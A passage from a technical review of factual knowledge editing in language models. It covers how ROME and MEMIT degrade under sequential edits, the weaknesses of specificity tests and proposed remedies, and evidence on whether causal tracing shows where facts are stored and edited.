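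MEMIT's weak point was specificity, which fell by ten points. It did well on GPT-NeoX, with an overall score of 82.0, and on 10,000 true facts from zsRE, where the edited GPT-J answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the paraphrases correctly. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and every editing method had trouble changing an athlete's sport. Mixing different relations in one batch made little difference. For small numbers of edits, ROME carried the new facts to more paraphrases than MEMIT, probably because of ROME's strict condition.

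### Editing one fact after another

All 10,000 MEMIT edits came from one calculation on an unedited model. But corrections to a deployed model would arrive over months, so each edit would have to start from weights already changed by earlier edits. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli studied this sequential editing in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). They took four samples of 1,000 facts each from CounterFact and applied each sample one fact at a time. Along the way, they repeatedly tested whether new edits worked, whether earlier ones still held, and how well the model did on four language tasks, such as recognizing paraphrases.

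With ROME, the damage came in two phases. At first nearly every edit succeeded, but the score for neighbouring facts fell steadily, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, and its performance on the language tasks declined. Then, after somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit broke the model. The model lost almost all the earlier edits and failed the language tasks, and new edits soon stopped working.

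Gupta and colleagues called these "disabling edits" and found that they broke even the original model when applied first, so accumulated damage from earlier edits was not the cause. The disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

When MEMIT was also run one fact at a time, it lasted for about 1,400 edits in GPT-J and forgot roughly a third as many earlier facts as ROME. No single MEMIT edit could break a fresh model, perhaps because the method divides each change among several layers. But some edits failed, and GPT-2 XL lost its ability to recognize paraphrases long before it suddenly collapsed. MEMIT could handle far more edits, 10,000, when it made them simultaneously. That way, one calculation can balance all the new facts against each other, which is impossible when later edits are not yet known.

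### Single edits that break a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how often a single edit disables a model. They used ROME to edit each fact in CounterFact, starting from the original model each time, and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences rose above 1,000. This happened for 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). Fewer than one in 250 edits caused collapse in each model, which helps to explain why average scores had not revealed the problem.

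In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391. The model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61.4% to zero, and its accuracy on two-choice questions about everyday physical situations fell from 75.4% to 51.9%, barely above chance. In most of the harmful edits to the two GPT models, the subject was a single common word at the start of the prompt. For example, changing the creator of "Minecraft" from Microsoft to IBM broke GPT-2 XL.

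The cause turned out to be a fault in ROME's code. In the closed-form update, the direction is *d* = *C*⁻¹*k*∗, and the same key *k*∗, averaged over random prefixes, should appear throughout the formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the code used *k*∗ in some places and in others a key *k*° computed from the prompt without any prefix. In effect, it calculated

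Λ = (*v*∗ − *W*₀*k*°) ÷ (*d*ᵀ*k*°)

This makes little difference if the two keys are similar, but if they are very different, *d*ᵀ*k*° can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update enormous.

In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same fault and explained why it affected so few facts. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for normal ones. The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J its activations are quite unlike those of later tokens. A one-word subject at the start of a prompt therefore has an unusual key, which becomes ordinary once a prefix moves the word to a later position. Llama 2 avoids this problem because it places a special marker before every text, and removing the marker makes it vulnerable too. Llama 2 still collapsed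 in 21 cases, all involving names ending in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", which nobody had explained.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code and made 5,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence. The sudden collapse did not occur, and the overall score was 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original code. But the score for neighbouring facts was only 59.5, compared with 80.6 when they applied the same edits separately. They acknowledged that the correction did not prevent the gradual failure.

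Even with consistent keys, only 5.2% of the edits that had broken GPT-2 XL succeeded. A prompt that begins with the subject still produces the unusual key, and nothing has been stored under that key. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the test prompts, every edit succeeded, but the model gave the new fact for only 16.9% of paraphrased prompts.

### What the specificity tests missed

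One of the edits that broke GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, yet the edit scored perfectly for specificity. Another edit, which moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, scored zero for specificity but left the model's general abilities intact. Yang and colleagues used this pair to show that the usual specificity test is a poor measure of the model's overall condition. The test covers only a few prompts, and each requires just a word or two in response.

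Hidden damage can also be much closer to the edited fact. CounterFact's neighbour test presents each related subject in isolation. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) extended the dataset with prompts that mention the edited fact first, along the lines of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in". On this new version, CounterFact+, the edited models' answers about other subjects often shifted towards the new object. This matters because a conversation about one Paris landmark is quite likely to turn to another.

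CounterFact compares the probabilities of only two objects, so a prompt about the Louvre can pass even if the probability of "Paris" has fallen sharply or "London" has overtaken both "Paris" and "Rome". Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare all the next-word probabilities before and after the edit. By these stricter standards, the editors they tested had low specificity.

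A more basic problem is that testing an edit requires knowing what the model believed beforehand. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) put 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions to an unedited Llama 3, and another language model judged that only about 33% of the answers agreed with the dataset. If the model was wrong before the edit, a test that counts correct answers cannot detect a change from one wrong answer to another. The paper also criticizes tests that compare a model's output with a fixed correct answer because they ignore the many reasonable responses to an open question, and because biases unrelated to the question can affect the score.

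This makes one result from the MEMIT experiments less reassuring. After 10,000 zsRE edits, GPT-J's accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. But the model had already been wrong about nearly three-quarters of those facts, so the test could detect damage to only about a quarter of them. On CounterFact's harder neighbour test, the model lost ten points after the same number of edits.

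### Losses in general abilities

Most users would notice a loss of reasoning or reading ability sooner than one wrong fact. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested edited versions of GPT-2 XL and two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization and dialogue. With ROME, performance fluctuated and tended to fall as edits accumulated. Editing knowledge neurons was much worse, and one such edit cut the first Llama model's scores to nearly zero on every task. Larger batches of MEMIT or MEND edits usually did more harm than smaller ones, so making all the edits at once does not prevent the damage.

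Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tracked the decline in more detail. The table shows Llama 2's percentage accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, after sequential edits from CounterFact. PMET is another locate-and-edit method.

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
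| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | not given | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | not given | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Random guessing on four-choice questions would score 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer produces answers at all. After 10,000 edits, the models that Li and colleagues tested returned only empty strings or random characters. The damage is harder to notice after fewer edits. After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 still wrote fluent English when given an arithmetic problem about program downloads, but it answered 9, where the unedited model correctly answered 366.

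In some of Li and colleagues' results, editing appears to harm some abilities more than others, although they concluded that it affects them about equally. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama 2's accuracy on MMLU had fallen by only about 3% of its original value, while its success rate on arithmetic problems had fallen by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%. Results also varied between models. PMET did no harm to Llama 2 in 1,000 edits but reduced the scores of Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, to zero after 20. Larger models withstood ROME edits better than smaller ones, and models trained to follow instructions declined somewhat more slowly. Scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic language also declined after a few dozen edits with most methods.

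The papers do not settle what determines the size of these losses. Yang and colleagues also applied 107 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 in sequence, leaving out the facts known to cause collapse. ROME left the model almost unharmed, with its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage falling from 68.1% to 67.3%. With MEND, that accuracy fell to zero. Li and colleagues found the reverse using the same model and dataset, with ROME destroying the model after 100 edits and MEND leaving it intact after 1,000. They warn that results depend heavily on each method's settings, which may explain the disagreement. They also focused on general abilities rather than on whether the edits worked, so MEND may have preserved the model by changing very little.

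### Why the damage accumulates

Overlapping keys explain some of the gradual damage. A rank-one update leaves the output unchanged only for keys at right angles to its direction, so each edit adds a small error to many other associations, and the errors add up. ROME also computes *C* only once, from ordinary text, so later edits don't specially protect the facts that earlier edits inserted, which helps explain why the model forgets them.

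The total change in the weights grows as well. Gu and colleagues found that after one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 10% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 17.1% of their original value. After 15 edits, 52.2% of the entries had. Gupta and colleagues argue that the layers of a transformer are trained to work together, so a layer that drifts far enough from its original weights will produce outputs that the other layers cannot use. In their experiments, the distance from the original weights grew steadily, then jumped when the model collapsed.

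*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) examined what an edit disrupts, which a distance alone does not show. It used a small transformer trained on invented facts about 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. Each fact stated which entity was one to four places away from another in either direction, which gave 24 relations across the three orders. After training, the model's internal representations of the entities formed rings that matched the circles in the data.

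When Nishi and colleagues edited one fact with ROME, the rings became distorted and sometimes broke up completely. The model then made mistakes about entities the edit had not mentioned and about facts it could previously infer. Moving an entity further from its original place did more damage. They saw similar effects in pre-trained Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week, which those models also represent as a ring.

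The experiment gives a concrete reason why an edit can spread. If many facts share one geometrical structure, an editor cannot move one point without disturbing the rest. But the invented world is unusually strict because its relations all constrain each other. Changing one fact alone makes the others inconsistent, whereas moving the Space Needle to Paris contradicts far fewer facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how damage can happen than of how much to expect in a large model.

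Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the damage in the weight matrices of Llama 3. They used the singular value decomposition to split each matrix into rank-one pieces. Keeping only the largest pieces, enough to account for 5% of the total size, preserved about 62.6% of the model's performance on four language tasks. Adding random changes to the largest pieces reduced performance sharply, while changes of equal strength to the smallest pieces had little effect.

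Next they made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds of 100. The model was stable for about ten rounds, then deteriorated quickly, and had almost completely collapsed by the end. Over the same period, the directions of the largest pieces gradually turned until they were nearly at right angles to the original ones.

The match is suggestive, but the timing is not exact. Performance began to fall quickly after round 10, while the overall similarity between the old and new sets of large pieces dropped sharply only after about round 15. The match is also in some tension with the work on reversing edits, in which Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 of the largest pieces from one edited Llama 3 matrix without much effect on the model's general abilities. A model may still work after losing a few large pieces in one layer, but not after many pieces in several layers are distorted.

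### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to make each change smaller. Gu and colleagues proposed RECT, which keeps only the 40% of an edit's weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights. The edited model kept more than 94% of its efficacy and generalization, specificity improved, and most general abilities held up better, though sentiment analysis did not. Gu and colleagues left open whether the method would work for larger numbers of edits. Limiting individual edits does not stop them from accumulating. Fine-tuning with Zhu's constraint also restricts every change, but the 107 ordinary edits in Yang and colleagues' test still reduced Llama 2's accuracy at predicting last words from 68.1% to almost zero.

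*AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the direction of an edit instead of its size. It looks for directions that the stored keys do not use, known in mathematics as the null space of the keys, and projects each update onto them. If *P* is the matrix that carries out this projection, then *PK*₀ = 0, and

(*W*₀ + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *W*₀*K*₀

The old keys return exactly their old values, however large Δ is. For example, a memory with three columns might hold the keys (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Both have 0 in the third position, so *P* keeps only the third number of any vector. To raise the value for a new key (1, 1, 2) by 4, the editor can add 2 to the third column without changing the values for the stored keys.

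This protection has two limits. First, a real layer receives so many different keys that almost no direction is completely unused. AlphaEdit therefore has to treat directions that the sampled keys hardly use as free, which makes the guarantee approximate. Second, a new key may lie almost entirely in directions already in use. If the key in the example had been (1, 1, 0.1), the same edit would have required a change of 40 instead of 2. The editor must then either make a very large change or store the new fact poorly.

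Later tests suggest that the method only delays the decline. Zhang and colleagues made long sequences of CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE, a method that limits how much accumulated edits can disturb a matrix. All three did well in short runs, but their efficacy and the model's general abilities declined as the number of edits grew.

Their own remedy, REVIVE, can be added to any of these editors. It rewrites each proposed update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions,

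Δ = Σᵢⱼ α*ᵢⱼ* *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ

where *v*ⱼ is an input direction, *u*ᵢ is an output direction and α*ᵢⱼ* is the strength of the link between them. It then sets α*ᵢⱼ* to zero if either direction belongs to one of the largest pieces, so the edit can use only the smaller ones. AlphaEdit protects the inputs that ordinary text produces, while REVIVE protects both the inputs and the outputs that carry most of the matrix's weight.

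In a test of 10,000 edits, made in 100 rounds of 100, MEMIT alone deteriorated rapidly on zsRE. With REVIVE, MEMIT's efficacy in Llama 3 was 83.45%, and it did better than RECT and PRUNE, two methods designed for sequential editing. Zhang and colleagues also tested REVIVE on sequences of up to 20,000 edits. REVIVE lowered the score for neighbouring facts with one editor, NSE. The researchers suspect that NSE's higher score without REVIVE was trivial, which is plausible because an editor whose changes fail also leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

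RECT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and REVIVE all restrict how the weights change, but users care about the output. De Cao and colleagues found that limiting changes in the outputs preserved far more of the model's other answers than limiting changes in the weights. Their comparison involved single edits to a small model, but it is a reason to test remedies on the edited model's output as well as on how far its weights have moved.

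## Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it, 2023 to 2026

ROME and MEMIT choose which layers to edit by causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores internal states to see which ones bring the right answer back. Both average the traces of many facts, so they put every new fact into the same layers, regardless of its own trace. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layers where restoring states has the strongest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on individual facts and found almost no support for it.

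### A test on individual facts

Hase and colleagues used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and about a tenth of CounterFact. GPT-J completed only a third of those prompts correctly, and they kept just those, so that there would be some knowledge to locate. That left 652 facts. For each fact they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

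tracing effect = (*P*(restored) − *P*(corrupted)) ÷ (*P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted))

A value of 1 means that the restoration fully recovered the original probability of the right answer.

The layers with the strongest effects varied widely between facts. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, counting from 1 as Hase and colleagues do (the MEMIT team numbered these layers 3 to 8). Many facts peaked elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The peaks are only approximate, because they moved towards the two ends of the model when Hase and colleagues restored fewer layers at once. This shift occurred mainly because a wide window gets cut short at the first and last layers.

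They then edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, its usual layer in GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers from 1 to 28. Their measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability *P* of the new, false object, as a share of the greatest possible rise:

rewrite score = (*P*(after) − *P*(before)) ÷ (1 − *P*(before))

An edit that raises the probability from 20% to 80% has a rewrite score of 0.75. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit at that layer. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

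Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all nine layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer. This makes the 94.7% less impressive and left little for tracing to explain. Paraphrased prompts are a better test because their scores varied more. For these, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing added 2.4 points. That gain was statistically significant but too small to be much use in choosing a layer. For neighbouring facts, tracing added half a point.

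The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for the zsRE questions, and when Hase and colleagues set states to zero instead of restoring them. They then repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, to address the possibility that most facts are spread across all layers, so an edit anywhere would hit the right place. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts.

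### Averages and individual facts

These results are compatible with the evidence that Meng and colleagues gave for ROME, which was that both their traces and the success of ROME edits peaked, on average, in the middle layers. For example, one fact might trace to layer 4, another to layer 6 and a third to layer 8, while all three are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average trace would then match the best layer to edit, even though two of the three facts trace to a worse one.

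In Hase and colleagues' experiments, the best approach was to ignore the causal traces and always edit an early-to-middle layer. This weakens the explanation of why ROME and MEMIT work, because a successful edit at a fixed layer no longer shows that the model stored the original fact there. It doesn't make either method less effective, since both already edit fixed layers in that range.

The best layer also depends on what an edit is supposed to preserve. Before each edit, Hase and colleagues had the model write five short texts describing the subject, starting from its name and the words "is a". After the edit, they measured how much worse the model predicted those texts. This tests whether the edit changed what kind of thing the model treats the subject as, a problem that Meng and colleagues had tried to prevent with a penalty. Edits to later layers generally did better on this measure,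 the reverse of the trend for the other scores. When Hase and colleagues averaged all the scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best layers moved slightly towards the middle.

### Erasing, reinforcing and forcing facts

Tracing is a search for the states that restore a right answer, whereas a CounterFact edit installs a wrong one, so the traces might be more useful for a different kind of edit. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four more tasks, each resembling tracing in some respect. Their example was the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. The last column of the table gives the most that tracing added, for any of four editors, to the variance explained by the choice of layer. The editors were ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning with Zhu's constraint on one layer or on five.

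| Task | What the edited model should do | Added by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer it gave when noise hid the university's name | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely than before | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when noise hides the name | 3.2 points |

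Fact forcing has no practical use, but it is the editing task most like tracing, with the same noisy input and the same desired answer. It was the only task where tracing results had a clear positive relationship with editing success, and only for fine-tuning. In that case, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 66.6%. Editing five layers at once, to match the five that tracing restored, did not strengthen the relationship.

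The figure for erasure matters for unlearning, the removal of private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Causal tracing was almost no help with erasure, although knowing where a fact is should help most when the aim is to delete it. Other ways of locating knowledge may do better. In 2024, Guo and colleagues reported that removal was more robust when they confined it to components chosen for their role in how the model recalls facts. This is compatible with the result from Hase and colleagues, who measured how far an edit suppressed an answer, not how well the suppression held up afterwards.

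### What a successful edit proves

Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows which internal states carry information about a fact while the model runs, which is a different question from where a change to the weights will alter the answer. They still thought tracing had been worthwhile because it had drawn attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better, on average, than at other tokens. They pointed out that nobody had yet checked whether this holds for individual facts.

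Their conclusion casts doubt on a common test for whether researchers have found the right part of a network, which is to change that part and see whether the expected effect follows. Bau and colleagues used this test on the tree units, and Dai and colleagues used it on knowledge neurons.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how misleading editing can be as evidence for localization. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 32 attention layers with 32 heads each. An earlier method had trained a simple classifier on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then added a steering vector to each of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, which made the model more truthful.

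To test whether those heads were special, Wang and Veitch added steering vectors of the same kind to 16 random sets of 16 heads as a control. The results were much worse, and often there was no noticeable effect. But the method calculates its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so the random heads might have failed because they received poor vectors, not because they were the wrong heads.

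So Wang and Veitch used gradient descent to search for the best possible edit at each location, training on pairs of true and false answers. Their edit changes the state after an attention layer as follows:

*r*₁ = *r*₀ + (*a* · *o*) *Wb*

where *r*₀ is the state without the edit, *o* contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, and *W* is the matrix that converts those outputs into a change in the running state. The vector *b* is the direction of the edit, and is zero except for the chosen heads. The vector *a* determines how strong the edit is for a given input.

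With these edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as edits with no restriction on the heads. In many cases, the random sets that had failed before also did about as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five of them worked just as well. None of the five had an especially accurate classifier.

The single-head result is somewhat less local than it sounds, because *a* can draw on every head in the layer even when *b* acts through only one. Truthfulness is also a broad habit that a model might express in many ways, so the result may not carry over fully to a single fact. But it is still relevant to ROME, which also uses gradient descent to find a vector that produces the new answer, and so may also succeed at a layer that had little to do with the old one.

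Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this can happen when an intervention changes the output through a "dormant parallel pathway", a route the model does not normally use.

For example, suppose a layer passes on two numbers. The first is 1 for subjects in Paris and −1 for subjects in Rome, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second would make the model answer "Paris" if it rose to 1, but it stays at 0 for all ordinary text, and the model works out its usual answer by some other route. A Parisian subject has the state (1, 0) and a Roman one has (−1, 0). If we replace the Roman state's component along the direction (1, 1) with the Parisian state's, that component changes from (−0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), so the state becomes (0, 1) and the model answers "Paris".

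The answer depends on a number that carries no information about location, while the number that does carry it has no effect. Someone who saw only the answer would wrongly conclude that the model represents location along the direction (1, 1). Makelov and colleagues do not reject this type of experiment, but they argue that it needs further evidence that the model itself uses the direction.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, built a tool that ranks possible next words from a model's running state after each layer. They used it to compare how GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" before and after a ROME edit that changed the birthplace to Germany. Before the edit, "South", the first word of "South Africa", became the top candidate only around layer 42 of 48. After the edit, which was made at layer 17, "Germany" was already on top at layer 24. The edited model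 gave the desired answer, but apparently did not arrive at it in the way it had recalled the original. Tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and editing there gave similar results. This is a single example, so it does not establish a general rule.

### Neurons for grammar and neurons for people

Knowledge neurons were an attempt to trace facts to individual neurons rather than whole layers. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method for finding them to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go before singular nouns, and "these" and "those" before plural ones. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences that tested the rule, they found one neuron in BERT that scored highly for both singular words and another that scored highly for both plural words. The method located grammatical number as precisely as it locates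 facts.

The search finds few neurons partly because Niu and colleagues set it to adjust a threshold until two to five remain. It will therefore return a handful of neurons for almost anything, even information spread widely across the network. Suppressing the neurons changed the words' probabilities but had little effect on which word the model predicted.

Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They found that ROME edits failed when a test replaced a word with a synonym or reversed the relation between subject and object. They also used Dai and colleagues' search method to find neurons for grammar, which shows that the method is not specific to facts. This does not refute Dai and colleagues' evidence that the neurons they found contribute to recall.

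A more recent study makes a better case for localization at this scale by looking for neurons that belong to a subject instead of a fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, call these neurons entity cells. The name is based on the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. They used varied prompts about the same subject, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. After adjusting for each neuron's activity on unrelated text, they gave it the score

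stability = (mean activity)² ÷ (standard deviation)

which is high for a neuron that responds strongly to every prompt about the subject. They repeated this for 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, and took the top neuron for each.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Multiplying the activity of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 reduced a normalized score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test, which required recall to fall substantially for the matching subject without general damage to the model. A multiplier of −3 reverses a neuron's effect, so the test is harsher than switching the neuron off.

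Yona and colleagues also tried the opposite. They replaced the name in each question with "X", set the activations at that position to the average for all subjects, and activated the missing subject's neuron. For 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five candidates 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% both with the average activations alone and with another subject's neuron. The 63.3% is probably optimistic, because they chose the activation strength that worked best for each subject, but the difference from the controls is very large.

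Most misspellings of Obama's name led to one neuron, and "Paris" in several languages led to another. This suggests that the neurons respond to identity and not just to spelling. But in the full list of neurons, Madrid shares its neuron with Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Both names in each pair end with the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured the activity at that word. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to a word more than to a particular subject.

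The evidence was weaker in the six other models tested, and the study covered only popular subjects. Even so, the results fit one part of ROME's design well. ROME's key identifies the subject but not the relation, and these neurons seem to do the same, giving the model access to many facts about Obama at once. The results do not show that each fact has its own neuron.

### Stages of recall

Meng and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that models store facts in MLP layers in the middle of the network and retrieve them at the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact. Later work affects these claims differently.

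In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account of recall as a process. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarize the process in three stages:

1. Attention in the early layers gathers the tokens of a name into its last token.
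2. Early-to-middle layers, mainly their MLP parts, add many attributes of the subject to the state at that token. This stage is called enrichment.
3. Information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt, and attention there extracts the matching attribute from the subject's state.

This account keeps the main outline of the 2022 hypothesis, but in it early attention is essential, and the lookup builds up attributes gradually instead of retrieving one stored answer.

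### The subject's last token

The claim about the last token of the subject has held up best, including in models with quite different designs. Mamba, for example, is a language model with neither attention nor MLP layers. Each of its blocks adds this vector to the running state:

*o* = *W*ₒ(*s* ⊗ *g*)

where *s* brings in information from earlier tokens, *g* is a gate calculated from the current token's state, ⊗ multiplies matching entries, and *W*ₒ is a matrix of weights. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts by swapping one subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan, instead of adding noise. As in GPT, the strongest effects were at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers and at the end of the prompt in the later layers.

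They speculated that this happens because the model reads text in order. The end of a name is the first point where the model can recognize the whole subject, so it makes sense to look up facts there. If so, a model that uses the words on both sides of each position should favour the name's last token less.

Masked-diffusion language models start with a row of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, using the text both before and after each blank. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) nevertheless found the same site, at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle MLP layers. One of their two main models, Dream, might have inherited this pattern because its training started from the weights of an ordinary language model, but the other, LLaDA, was trained as a diffusion model from scratch. Reading left to right is therefore unlikely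 to be the whole explanation. It may still strengthen the pattern, since the effects in the diffusion models were weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models, even for facts that both predicted with equal confidence.

Park and Jo also measured where editing worked best, using an adapted version of MEMIT to insert 500 facts at once. Editing worked best at the subject's last token, well at its first token, and much worse at positions after the subject. The best layers only partly overlapped with the layers identified by tracing, so they chose the layers by trying them out. This matches Hase and colleagues' conclusion that tracing is a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer.

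Although the location was shared, editing deteriorated much more in the diffusion models than in ordinary ones when the new object was several tokens long. The editor had optimized its change for a completely blank answer, but a diffusion model has to continue from partly completed answers as it writes. Including partly completed answers in the optimization substantially improved the results.

### MLP layers, attention and experts

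The claim that facts are in the MLP layers has had a more mixed reception. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models on samples of 100 facts that each model could recall. When they restored states at the subject's last token, early MLP layers had strong effects in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers also had strong effects.

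A different test still favoured the MLP layers. Choe and colleagues restored a state but kept either the attention output or the MLP output corrupted in the layer where its effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored state's effect this removed:

| Model | MLP corrupted | Attention corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 84% | 8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (1B) | 89% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |

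Choe and colleagues put more trust in a third test, in which they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 candidate words were related to the subject. In the Qwen models, removing early attention greatly reduced that count. They concluded that these models keep many of their facts in early attention layers and that editing methods should target those layers.

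The stages of recall suggest another explanation. If early attention assembles the name, the MLP layers cannot retrieve the right subject's facts without it, even if they contain all the facts. Other studies of Qwen models point the same way. Yona and colleagues found their clearest entity neurons in the early MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B, and Park and Jo found that its main site was in the MLP layers, with a smaller contribution from early attention. The MLP part of the hypothesis therefore seems incomplete for Qwen, but the evidence does not show that it is wrong.

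Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component in Mamba that matched the role of MLP layers in transformers, because every component with strong effects at the subject's last token also had strong effects at the end of the prompt. ROME still worked on any of three matrices in each block, over a wide range of early and middle layers, and did best on *W*ₒ, which produces the block's output. So an editing method can use a matrix as an associative memory even in a network with no specialized place for recalling facts.

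Mixture-of-experts models divide each MLP layer into separate networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether a layer's effect comes from a single expert. For each of two models, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, and another 128 to test the choice.

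In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the router picks 8 of 128 experts, a single expert in layer 44 accounted for 51.4% of the layer's average effect. The effect depended on the fact, since restoring the same expert's contribution from a different fact did not help. But even restoring the contribution from the matching fact never made the right answer the model's top choice. In Mixtral, where the router picks 2 of 8 experts, the selected expert did worse than other active experts in its layer, though the pair the router chose had a stronger effect on average than other pairs.

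These measurements come from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, not from the subject. Lu and colleagues say the measurements do not show where a model stores knowledge. Still, they are evidence that a successful restoration of a whole layer can hide quite different arrangements inside it.

### One layer or many

The evidence has counted most strongly against the idea that a fact is located in one particular layer. Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 CounterFact prompts each on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, looking for the smallest sets of layers each model needed to process a subject before it could give the right answer.

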